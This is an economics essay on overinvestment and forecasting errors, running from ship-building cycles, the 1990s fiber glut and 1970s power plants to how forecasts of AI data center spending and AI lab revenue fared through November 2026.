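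They found that ship earnings return quickly to normal after a boom, largely because owners respond to high earnings by adding ships. Yet secondhand prices rise and fall as though the earnings would last. When earnings are high, used ships are expensive and owners order many new ones. Competition from the new ships then reduces the profits that buyers at the peak paid for, and returns are low.

Low returns after a boom do not prove that anyone made a mistake, since owners might knowingly accept less when business feels safe. Greenwood and Hanson's explanation is a model in which owners make both errors. They overestimate the persistence of demand, believing it to be $\hat\rho$ when it is $\rho$, and they foresee only a share $1-c$ of the ships that the industry is adding. The equations in Greenwood and Hanson's *Internet Appendix* (2013) imply that the average return on a ship over the next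 period is

$$E_t[R_{t+1}] = r - \frac{c\,v_Q\,i_t + (\hat\rho-\rho)\,v_A\,(A_t-\bar A)}{P_t}$$

Here $r$ is the return owners expect, $P_t$ is the price of a ship, $i_t$ is the number of ships the industry is adding, and $A_t - \bar A$ is how far demand is above normal. One more ship in the fleet lowers the sum of each ship's next earnings and resale price by $v_Q$, and one more unit of demand raises it by $v_A$. So owners' returns fall short of their expectations in proportion to the ships they failed to foresee, plus the demand that faded sooner than they expected. Each error also makes the other more costly, because both lead owners to order more ships.

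The owners in this model know that the boom will end and correctly understand normal conditions, but their only error is in how they expect the industry to return to them.

The two errors would produce different patterns in returns. If owners only neglected competition, returns would be lowest after the heaviest ordering, and current profits would not improve the prediction. If they only overestimated persistence, high profits would predict low returns, but among periods with equal profits, returns would be higher after heavier ordering. This is because owners order more when profits come from a shortage of ships, which takes time to fix, than when they come from a surge in demand, which fades. Greenwood and Hanson (2013) found that the model fit the data only when it included both errors.

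A given amount of neglect causes more or less overbuilding depending on how expensive it is to build fast. The table applies the model's equations to a lasting rise in demand that leaves the industry 100 ships short. It assumes that the required return is 10% a year, that owners forecast demand correctly, and that new ships arrive after one year.

| Share of the expansion that owners foresee | Ships added in the first year if building fast is expensive | If it is cheap | If it costs nothing extra |
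|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 | 84 | 100 |
| 70% | 58 | 114 | 143 |
| 20% | 116 | 296 | 500 |

In the "expensive" column, one extra ship in the fleet lowers each ship's yearly earnings by half as much as one extra order raises the price of a ship, and in the "cheap" column by five times as much. The last column matches the simplified formula, which is therefore the extreme case where nothing slows the builders down. At the other end, owners who miss 30% of the expansion build too fast but never end up with too many ships, because they see the actual fleet every year and adjust. Longer lead times weaken that protection because owners place several rounds of orders before the first ship arrives.

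L'Huillier and colleagues added competition neglect to a model of the whole economy. In their model, companies respond to a rise in productivity by investing too much at first and too little later, although productivity never drops below normal. They assumed that companies foresee only 10% of any departure from normal investment. They chose that figure to reproduce the low returns that follow high share prices, not by measuring what managers believe.

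### Fiber networks and the 100-day doubling

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported, on thin evidence, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. *Words Matter* (TaoSecurity, 2003), a blog post, traced the department's citation to a phone interview with someone at JD Power and Associates, a market research firm. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, identified another version of the claim on page 8 of the report. That version credited UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom, and cited a white paper from the software company Inktomi. The white paper in turn credited UUNET's chief scientist.

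Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, had been measuring internet traffic with a colleague. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, when the public first went online. By 1997 it was back to doubling roughly every year, as it had in the early 1990s. The table compares the paper's estimates for US backbones (the main long-distance links) with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

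| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim that traffic was doubling every three months was off by a factor of more than 1,000 by the end of 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko showed that anyone could have caught the error with arithmetic. If traffic had doubled that often from the end of 1994, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* points out that Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), nevertheless wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. A UUNET executive was still repeating a similar figure in September 2000.

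This goes beyond ordinary extrapolation because people were wrong about the present as well as the future. Some of those who spread the number sold network services or advised investors in them. But the number had once been true, which made it easy to believe.

Carriers also mistakenly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole networks. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of US long-distance bandwidth, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Voice calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, and private data lines used the other 45% and grew 40% a year. With the internet doubling annually, those rates imply that total demand grew about fourfold by the end of 2001, which matches Odlyzko's estimate.

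Over the same four years, carriers increased their long-distance fiber mileage fivefold, which alone would have roughly matched demand. But engineers also learned to send many colors of light through one fiber, which raised each fiber's capacity about 100-fold, so total potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Most of the glut, measured in bits, came from better equipment that could work on both old and new cables. A forecaster of computing supply could make the same mistake by counting new data centers and ignoring the gains from each new generation of chips.

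Some people in the industry thought a glut was impossible because any new capacity would fill up. The telecom analyst Jack Grubman said that "capacity actually creates demand in this business." Coffman and Odlyzko checked a case that seemed to support this view. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to North America, and it reported in a press release that afternoon use had quickly passed 80 of the 90 megabits per second available. But according to JANET's traffic logs, the volume of data rose by less than a third, and average weekday use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to around 35%.

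Shareholders and lenders took much of the loss. TaoSecurity quotes an estimate by Odlyzko, published in The Economist, that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Sidak (2002), in *Why Did the U.S. Telecommunications Industry Collapse?*, describes Global Crossing as bankrupt and WorldCom as close to it. Powell (2002), in *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, a speech he gave as FCC chairman, put the damage at nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value. He also spoke of corporate scandals and fierce competition, so the traffic forecasts do not explain all of these losses. Internet users gained because the fiber was still in the ground, and Odlyzko described it as practically free.

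The industry had not always been too optimistic. For years before the boom, data was such a small part of traffic that its fast growth hardly showed in the totals, and demand for bandwidth in the 1990s repeatedly took carriers by surprise. Forecasters also sometimes saw a slowdown coming. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970. At that rate, there would have been 200 billion by 2000, but projections from around 1970 put future growth at 25% to 30%, which was about right.

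### Power stations for demand that never came

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from the end of the Second World War to 1973, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. In 1974 the National Electric Reliability Council published their combined forecasts, which projected that peak demand would grow more than 7% a year for the next ten years. But fuel and electricity prices rose after the 1973 oil crisis, and electricity sales grew only a little over 2% a year. By 1983 sales were about a quarter higher than in 1973, whereas 7% annual growth would have nearly doubled them.

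Reactors took around ten years to plan and build, so utilities had to commit long before they could tell whether slower growth was temporary. They cut their ten-year growth forecast almost every year, to about 3% by 1983, but throughout the 1970s each new forecast was still too high. In the terms of the revision regression, this was underreaction. Utilities had overestimated how persistent the old trend was and then gave too little weight to the evidence against it.

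Overestimating demand was enough to cause this excess capacity. Competition neglect can't explain much of it, because each utility had a monopoly in its own area and no rival was building for the same customers. Utilities then raised prices to pay for the new plants, and customers responded by using less, which widened the gap between forecast and actual demand.

Utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade. Customers paid for part of the losses through their bills, and shareholders paid where state regulators refused to let utilities charge for unneeded plants. In the Pacific Northwest, the Washington Public Power Supply System started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

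### How far data centers resemble ships

Data centers share the features that make these cycles possible. Companies order chips, buildings and power years ahead, and waits for grid connections now lengthen the delay. Rents and revenue growth stay high while capacity is short, but they are a poor guide to what will happen once everything on order is running. Amazon's fast-growing cloud sales show current demand, but they are much weaker evidence about 2029, when rivals' sites will be open too.

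Shipping has a great many owners, though, while five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. A large company knows its own plans, so it can miss only what others are building. With $N$ companies of equal size, the simplified formula becomes

$$X = \frac{D}{1 - c\,\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)}$$

If five companies each overlook 30% of what their rivals are building, together they would build 132 units of capacity to fill a shortage of 100. Many small builders making the same error would build 143. The big cloud companies also publish their spending plans and talk to the same chip suppliers, so they probably overlook less of their rivals' building than shipowners do. They may still overbuild knowingly to keep ahead of one another, but that would not be a forecasting error.

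The harm also depends on how far prices have to fall before customers use the extra capacity. In Greenwood and Hanson's model, owners lose more from competition neglect when demand hardly responds to price. If cheaper computing leads to many new uses, owners would lose less from a surplus of chips than from a surplus of ships. But the JANET logs are a reason to measure how much demand responds to price rather than assume it.

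A glut of AI chips could last for years, even though chips age much faster than ships, because most of the chips would be new. Suppose that an industry has 143 units, needs 100, and buys nothing more. If its equipment is spread evenly across all ages, retirements clear the surplus in about seven and a half years when units last 25 years, as a ship might, and in less than two when they last six, as Alphabet expects its servers to. But with the computing power sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, more than 80% of the total would be less than two years old, and retirements would need almost five years to clear the same surplus if demand stood still. Meanwhile, the chips would lose value every year, whereas the owners of unused fiber could wait for traffic to catch up.

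Many data centers also have customers under contract for years before they open, which protects the builder as long as the customers can pay. The Washington reactors had contracts too, in which eighty-eight utilities promised to pay for the two reactors whose bonds later defaulted, whether or not those reactors ever produced power. Lenders relied on those promises, but the state's supreme court ruled that the utilities had no authority to make them, and the bondholders took the loss. Contracts for computing power are more likely to fail because a customer runs out of money than because a court voids them. Much of the rent comes from a few AI labs that are relying on forecasts of their own revenue.

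## How forecasts of AI spending have fared since 2023

Analysts' forecasts of the big cloud companies' capex for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were all far too low compared with the spending the companies reported each quarter. Nobody can check the forecasts for 2028 to 2030 yet, but in November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its figure for 2030 by 40%. Companies will not know for several years whether they have built too many data centers.

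### Making forecasts and outcomes comparable

A forecast can appear to miss because it and the reported outcome count different things. Leases are a common cause, because cash capex includes servers that a company buys outright but not those it takes on finance leases. 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动* (2026) reports a Chinese brokerage's calculation that the cash capex of four big American companies rose 108% year over year in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald, who includes finance leases, got 84%. Both can be right if the companies paid cash for a larger share of their equipment than a year earlier. A forecast of 95% would have been too low on the first measure and too high on the second.

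The yearly totals below come from Vanguard. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, on Fitzgerald's site Platformonomics, gives the same total for 2025. It covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and includes finance leases. Its total for 2024 is $251 billion, so its growth rate for 2025 is 66%, compared with 73% from Vanguard's totals.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change from previous year |
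|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 (consensus) | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (consensus) | about 1,100 | about +40% |
| 2028–2030 (consensus) | 1,100–1,200 a year | roughly flat |

These totals only approximate AI investment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct them by treating everything the hyperscalers spend above their 2022 level as AI spending, then adding spending by private companies and companies outside the United States. Goldman's economists estimate that the usual hyperscaler total understates global AI investment in 2026 by about $200 billion and overstates investment inside the United States by about the same amount.

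### Three low forecasts in a row

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus forecast implied that hyperscaler capex would grow about 20% that year. It grew more than 50% in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). By December 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, 27% more than the companies spent in 2025.

The table compares these forecasts with two of the mechanical rules described earlier. One averages the past three years' growth, with the most weight on the latest year (λ = 0.5). The other assumes last year's growth will repeat.

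| Year | Analyst consensus | Weighted average of past growth | Last year's growth repeats | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 9% | −3% | 56% |
| 2025 | 20% | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| 2026 | 27% | 57% | 73% | 73–78% (company guidance) |

In dollars, the consensus forecast was too low by 23% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and between 27% and 29% in 2026. Differences in coverage could explain only a small part of this, because Goldman's measure of hyperscaler capex in the third quarter of 2025 was $106 billion and Fitzgerald's figures imply about $114 billion, a gap of 7%.

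Analysts' forecasts were more accurate than both rules in 2024, when past growth did not indicate what was coming, but less accurate than both in the next two years. If analysts thought of 20% as the normal rate, their 27% forecast for 2026 implies that only about an eighth of the previous year's excess growth would carry over. The companies' October guidance implies that all of it did. In terms of the earlier formula, analysts badly understated persistence, which is the opposite of extrapolation.

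The forecast for 2026 went through many vintages:

| Date | Forecast | 2026 capex ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Analyst consensus | 465 |
| December 2025 | Analyst consensus | 527 |
| January 2026 | Guidance, four companies | more than 640 |
| February 2026 | Company plans, with Oracle | 660–690 |
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI trend line, with Oracle | 770 |
| July 2026 | Guidance, four companies | 720–745 |
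| August 2026 | Analyst consensus | 794 |
| October 2026 | Guidance, four companies | 720–740 |

*AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) gives the February figure. Much of the analysts' error disappeared within weeks, when the companies announced their plans. So analysts had misjudged the immediate plans of a handful of companies that were probably well into their budgeting by December. The later rise to $794 billion overstates how much more anyone learned, because that consensus probably includes prepayments and leases that the December figure left out. Guidance from the four companies, a more consistent measure, rose by about 14% between January and October.

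Epoch AI based its trend line on a consistent measure, cash spending plus new finance leases, from the five companies' financial filings. In February, Epoch projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The other four companies' full-year guidance would bring the total to $770 billion if Oracle spent between $30 billion and $50 billion. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so to meet their guidance they need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

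Forecasters could also get close without extending a trend line. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs compared AI with earlier technology booms, in which investment had peaked at 1.5% of GDP or more, while AI capex had recently been 0.8%. Matching the telecom boom of the late 1990s would take $700 billion in 2026. Goldman concluded that the consensus could be as much as $200 billion too low, which would put spending at $727 billion, inside the companies' October range. That figure was an upper limit, and its accuracy was partly luck. It is still relevant to the question of bias, because it shows that a forecaster could see the likely direction and rough size of the error before the year began.

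Other professionals made the same mistake as the consensus. Fortune (2025) reported in October that JPMorgan analysts expected growth of 60% that year and 30% in 2026. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) gives one reason for such caution. The firm had based its earlier forecast partly on suppliers' own financial guidance, which the leading suppliers then kept beating. In May it raised its forecast of the market through 2030 by 25%.

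### A plateau that kept moving

Analysts have expected growth in AI spending to stop soon, and they have pushed the date back about once a year. In September 2025 they assumed a sharp slowdown in the last quarter of that year and in 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted by Fortune (2025). In January 2026 the consensus for 2025 to 2027 averaged $500 billion a year (Fortune, 2026). Subtracting $416 billion for 2025 and $527 billion for 2026 leaves about $560 billion for 2027, or growth of 6%. Rounding in the average could shift the 2027 figure by $75 billion either way. The consensus for 2027 is now about $1.1 trillion, and analysts expect spending to be flat from 2028.

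Older long-range forecasts missed by more. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews archived forecasts from the technology research firm Creative Strategies, along with forecasts by others. A June 2023 model put the total market for AI computing chips at $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data center division made $75.2 billion in revenue in a single quarter of early 2026, though that includes networking equipment. A May 2024 model put global data center capex at $500 billion in 2027. Four companies together are now on course to spend far more than that in 2026, mostly on data centers.

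Bajarin separates misses like Nvidia's from cases in which a newer forecast is merely higher than an older one, since "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong." The archive also contains forecasts that were too high. In an early survey, technology chiefs expected almost every company to be using AI in production by the end of 2024, but later surveys found that 30% were doing so in 2024 and 39% in 2025. People overestimated how soon ordinary companies would adopt AI, even as they underestimated how much a few companies would spend on it.

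By mid-2026 most long-range forecasts had risen substantially, but they still assumed that growth would slow. Spending on AI servers and storage more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, according to IDC, a market research firm. In July, IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) raised the firm's growth forecast for 2026 from about 53% to 56%, which would bring spending to $497 billion. It forecast $1.08 trillion in 2029 and $1.21 trillion in 2030, or growth of about 25% a year after 2026.

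### The November 2026 cuts

In July, UBS forecast that growth in AI spending would be 76% in 2026 and slow to 6% by 2028, according to Danilo Masoni of Reuters. The 2026 figure fits the companies' guidance well. UBS was unusual only in how soon it expected the slowdown. In October, Telecompaper reported that TrendForce had raised its forecast for 2027.

SemiAnalysis published the sharpest change on November 13, 11 days after the previous release of its model. The forecast covers accelerator spending, which is the number of chips sold multiplied by their average price, and excludes buildings and power. The new figures come mainly from 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). The old figure for 2030 comes from 钛媒体's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, and the old figures for 2028 and 2029 are calculated from the size of the cuts.

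| Year | Old forecast ($ billion) | New forecast ($ billion) | Cut | Old growth | New growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 392 | 392 | almost none | | |
| 2027 | 775 | 627 | 19% | 98% | 60% |
| 2028 | about 1,050 | 758 | 28% | 37% | 21% |
| 2029 | about 1,350 | 796 | 41% | 28% | 5% |
| 2030 | 1,531 | 923 | 40% | 13% | 16% |

The cuts from 2027 to 2030 add up to about $1.6 trillion. Spending still grows every year, though it nearly stalls in 2029.

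SemiAnalysis generally cut its forecasts of physical output by much less than its forecasts of spending. For 2030, it cut spending by 40%, the area of silicon in accelerators by 15%, and demand for the fast memory they use by 12%. Silicon area is the best guide to how much work chip factories such as TSMC's will have. The cuts to spending and silicon area imply that buyers will pay about 29% less per unit of area than previously forecast, so lower prices account for roughly two-thirds of the 2030 spending cut and less silicon for the rest. The forecast for 2028 is an exception, with memory demand cut by 30%, slightly more than spending.

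The new forecast has silicon area growing 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, nearly tripling in two years, while spending rises by only about a quarter. Buyers in 2029 would therefore pay less than half as much per unit of silicon as in 2027. According to 东方财富网's *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026), SemiAnalysis lowered its price assumption for Nvidia's next chip generation, Feynman, from about $110,000 to $98,000, and for the generation after that from about $191,000 to $118,000.

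Long-range dollar forecasts often depend on price assumptions. In March, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would need about $7.6 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2031. This baseline estimate used the price of one chip, Nvidia's Rubin, for every year and assumed that Nvidia would always receive 75% of spending on computing hardware. If chips became cheaper or buyers switched suppliers, the dollar estimate would be wrong even if the forecast amount of computing were right.

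SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for its revision and put the most weight on the first two:

- The leading AI labs added new annualized revenue more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis reduced the computing power it expects them to add, so that their revenue could plausibly pay for it.
- Lenders and shareholders became more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially projects with no hyperscaler committed to using the capacity. Fewer sites will therefore have power ready when chips arrive.
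- The results of the US midterm elections delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data centers that were due to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and SemiAnalysis expects further regulatory delays to reduce capacity in 2028.

SemiAnalysis remains more optimistic about the labs' revenue than the average forecaster. It cut its spending forecast anyway, reasoning that lenders and investors act on average expectations, so those expectations determine which projects get funded.

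The cuts vary widely by supplier. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22% for 2027 and by 66% for 2030. It cut its forecast of Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips over 2026 to 2030 by only 11%, and left the forecast number of chips unchanged. Broadcom can guarantee its customers' borrowing, whereas Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds that now find it harder to raise money.

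Other forecasters agreed about a slowdown in 2028 but not about 2027. 文馨 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, a Chinese news report from late November, collected several of their figures:

- JPMorgan expects AI capex nearly to double in 2027 to $1.4 trillion, then to stop growing, or almost stop, by early 2028.
- Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex growth to fall to 12% in 2028.
- Capital Economics, a research firm, expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028.
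- Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler capex to grow 50% in 2027, to $1.2 trillion.

JPMorgan also expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on new data center capacity from 2027 to 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027 alone, so the plateau it forecasts would mean years of very high spending. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes an investor who also lowered her total. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower had projected $7 trillion of data center spending by 2030 and now thought it might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion. She said this on television two days before SemiAnalysis published, and gave no model for it. Some later reports, including 东方财富网's, date the SemiAnalysis cut to November 25, but they describe the same cut, since the figures are those of November 13.

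### Were the revisions too small or too large?

A forecaster who uses all available information cannot expect to revise in a particular direction. If $F_t[x]$ is today's best forecast of some outcome $x$, then

$$E_t\big[F_{t+1}[x] - F_t[x]\big] = 0$$

because anyone who expected to raise the forecast next month should raise it now. Analysts raised the 2026 consensus again and again, and they roughly doubled the implied forecast for 2027 during the year. That is what underreaction looks like.

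The revision regression compares forecast revisions with final errors, but there is only one nearly complete observation for AI capex. Between October and December 2025, analysts raised their forecast of 2026 growth by about 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27%. Actual growth will probably be another 46 to 51 points higher, so the error would be about three times the revision. In the long record of US business investment, the slope for consensus forecasts was about 1. Applying that slope in December would have raised the forecast from 27% to about 43%, less than halfway to the likely outcome.

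One observation cannot establish a slope, and the three low annual forecasts add little evidence because the same surprise about AI demand caused all three misses. Even if the causes were separate, an unbiased forecaster, equally likely to miss high or low, would miss low three times in a row one time in eight. Published forecasts may also lag behind what people believe. A portfolio manager at DWS, an asset manager, told Masoni in July that professional investors' own forecasts for 2027 were well above the analysts'. Goldman's December warning is better evidence of underreaction because it identified the error in advance.

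The regression cannot test whether SemiAnalysis overreacted in its forecasts for 2028 and beyond, because there are no outcomes yet. The midterm elections fell in the 11 days between its two releases, so part of the revision was a response to news. But SemiAnalysis gave the elections the least weight, and the third quarter had ended a month before the first release, though some details of the labs' revenue and of lenders' mood may have come out only in November. The revision was still very large for 11 days, probably because the firm updates its main assumptions only occasionally. If so, the earlier forecast was out of date when it appeared, which would be another case of underreaction, this time to bad news.

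The old forecast also seems to have been too high from the start. SemiAnalysis counts only accelerators, while IDC counts whole AI servers and storage, so the SemiAnalysis figure should normally be smaller. For 2026 it is 79% of IDC's, but for 2030 the old figure was 127% of IDC's July forecast. The new 2030 figure is 76%, so the November cut brought SemiAnalysis back into line with IDC, which had been more cautious all along. IDC may still cut its own figures.

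The old path did not simply extend the recent trend, since it had growth slowing from 98% in 2027 to 13% in 2030. It more likely overestimated prices. SemiAnalysis had assumed that Nvidia's later generations would cost far more than its current ones. In July, Bajarin likewise predicted that the average price across all semiconductors would nearly triple between 2025 and 2028, and blamed Creative Strategies' past misses partly on underestimating how fast chip prices would rise. Correcting for past errors in this way can become extrapolation if the trend changes just as forecasters accept it. It is unclear whether the trend has changed. CoreWeave said in November that it was largely sold out through 2027, and Thoelcke reports that rents for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter. But 东方财富网 reports that SpaceX cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%.

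The new forecast could also be an overreaction. If one quarter of slow revenue were the only reason for the cut, its effect on growth should fade in later years. Instead, SemiAnalysis lowered its growth forecast by 38 percentage points for 2027, 16 for 2028 and 23 for 2029. The larger cut for 2029 may reflect the new price assumptions rather than an overreaction to the third quarter. Past research gives little help in choosing between these explanations. Individual forecasters of US business investment showed no clear tendency to overreact or underreact, while laboratory participants overreacted most in long-term forecasts.

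SemiAnalysis most plausibly overestimated future prices, then was slow to react to weaker revenue and financing, and finally cut its forecast sharply in a single revision. The evidence for this comes from one firm, and a year of strong sales could still make the old forecast look right. Its two forecasts for 2027, $775 billion and $627 billion, can be checked against actual results in early 2028. Its forecasts for 2030, which differ by $608 billion, cannot be checked until 2031.

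## How AI revenue forecasts drive chip orders

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of chip spending partly because the leading AI labs were adding revenue more slowly. Slower growth alone can reduce orders, because a company buys much of its new equipment to serve sales it expects in the future. A lab's revenue forecast affects chip factories through contracts for computing power, cloud companies' budgets, and orders for chips and memory, and an error in the forecast can grow along the way.

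### Orders follow growth

Economists call the link between investment and the growth of sales the accelerator principle (the name has nothing to do with accelerator chips). Suppose that a cloud company needs equipment worth twice its yearly revenue and has to replace a fifth of it every year. Its orders in year $t$ are

$$I_t = v\,(S_t - S_{t-1}) + \delta K_{t-1}$$

where $S$ is revenue, $K$ is the value of its equipment, $v$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.2.

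| Year | Revenue | Equipment needed | Orders for growth | Orders for replacement | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | | | |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 4 | 220 | 440 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Revenue rises 10% in year 4, but orders fall by a quarter, because the company adds only 20 of revenue instead of 50. If revenue then stayed at 220, orders would drop to 88, all of them replacements.

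In practice the company has to order before it knows what it will sell, so its forecast takes the place of $S_t$. Suppose it expects revenue to grow by 50 in year 4, as it did in each of the previous two years. It then orders 180 instead of 120, so a forecast that is 14% too high raises orders by half. In year 5 revenue grows another 10%, to 242, which requires equipment worth 484. The company still has 400 after retirements, so it orders only 84. With accurate forecasts it would have ordered 120 in year 4 and 132 in year 5.

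Suppliers further up the chain face a larger swing in orders. A memory maker's sales, for example, follow chip orders. Suppose its machines can make 140 units in year 2, it retires a tenth of them each year, and it needs to make 160 units in year 3. It then buys enough machines to make 34 units. In year 4 orders drop to 120 units and its remaining machines can make 144, so it buys none.

AI companies do not keep a fixed ratio of equipment to revenue, so the principle predicts the direction of orders better than their size. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. Labs also buy computing power to train models that will earn money only later, and they pay for some of it with investors' money.

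### What the labs earned and what they expected

Both labs publicize annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The method assumes that revenue will stay at the latest month's level for the next twelve months. It gave $81 billion at the end of October, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year.

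*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures up to August. The last row of the table adds Anthropic's October figure to OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Combined annualized revenue ($ billion) | Added per month since the previous date ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 30 | |
| End of March | 55 | 8.3 |
| Around the end of July | 105 | 12.5 |
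| End of October | 131 | 8.7 |

Revenue grew by a quarter in the last three months, but the amount added each month fell by about 30%. If the ratio of equipment to revenue were fixed, orders for new capacity would fall by the same percentage. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts behind such figures are uncertain. The labs also count revenue differently when customers buy through a cloud platform, with Anthropic recording the full price and OpenAI only its share.

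Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter. Its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third. Revenue therefore rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

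You and Bye offered two explanations for the surge in sales earlier in the year. Coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to set off a single jump in sales, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold that year, then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each advance in ability may open a new market, in which case fast growth could last much longer. The slowdown since August fits the first explanation better, but three months is too short to rule out the second.

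Anthropic's revenue has tended to exceed its forecasts. It projected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and beat that by 6%. Its first-quarter forecast was further off. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that "we planned for a world of 10x growth per year" and that growth in the first quarter was 80-fold at an annual rate. Growth of 80-fold a year is threefold in a quarter, and tenfold a year is about 1.8-fold, so demand at the end of March was about 70% above plan. The website Audience Intelligence, which quotes Amodei's remark, misreads it as showing that Anthropic's projections were off by a factor of eight in a single quarter.

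Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* quotes a New York Times headline that Anthropic could grow 80-fold this year. From annualized revenue of $9 billion, that would have meant $720 billion by December. At its August to October pace, Anthropic would instead end the year at about $92 billion, close to the $90 billion that tenfold growth implies. The old plan for tenfold growth may prove nearly right for the full year, although it left Anthropic short of capacity in the spring.

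OpenAI, by contrast, fell short of its revenue target. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below target, which implies a target of around $60 billion. Landymore attributes the shortfall mainly to a disappointing debut for the GPT-6.2 model. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, cites slowing demand from businesses and consumers, but adds that a source told CNBC that OpenAI still considers its broader trend strong.

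OpenAI expected its growth to slow but was still too optimistic. Its revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, and two more months at that pace would have brought it to about $65 billion. Outsiders had been further off. In October, a report put OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). Some analysts have therefore greatly underestimated capex, while other people have greatly overestimated the revenue that is supposed to pay for it.

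### From forecasts to contracts

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

In that quarter its compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). These costs grew by about three-quarters while revenue grew by less than half. A simple accelerator model would have predicted the opposite, because the company added less revenue than in the quarter before. But Anthropic was still catching up with demand it had underestimated. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

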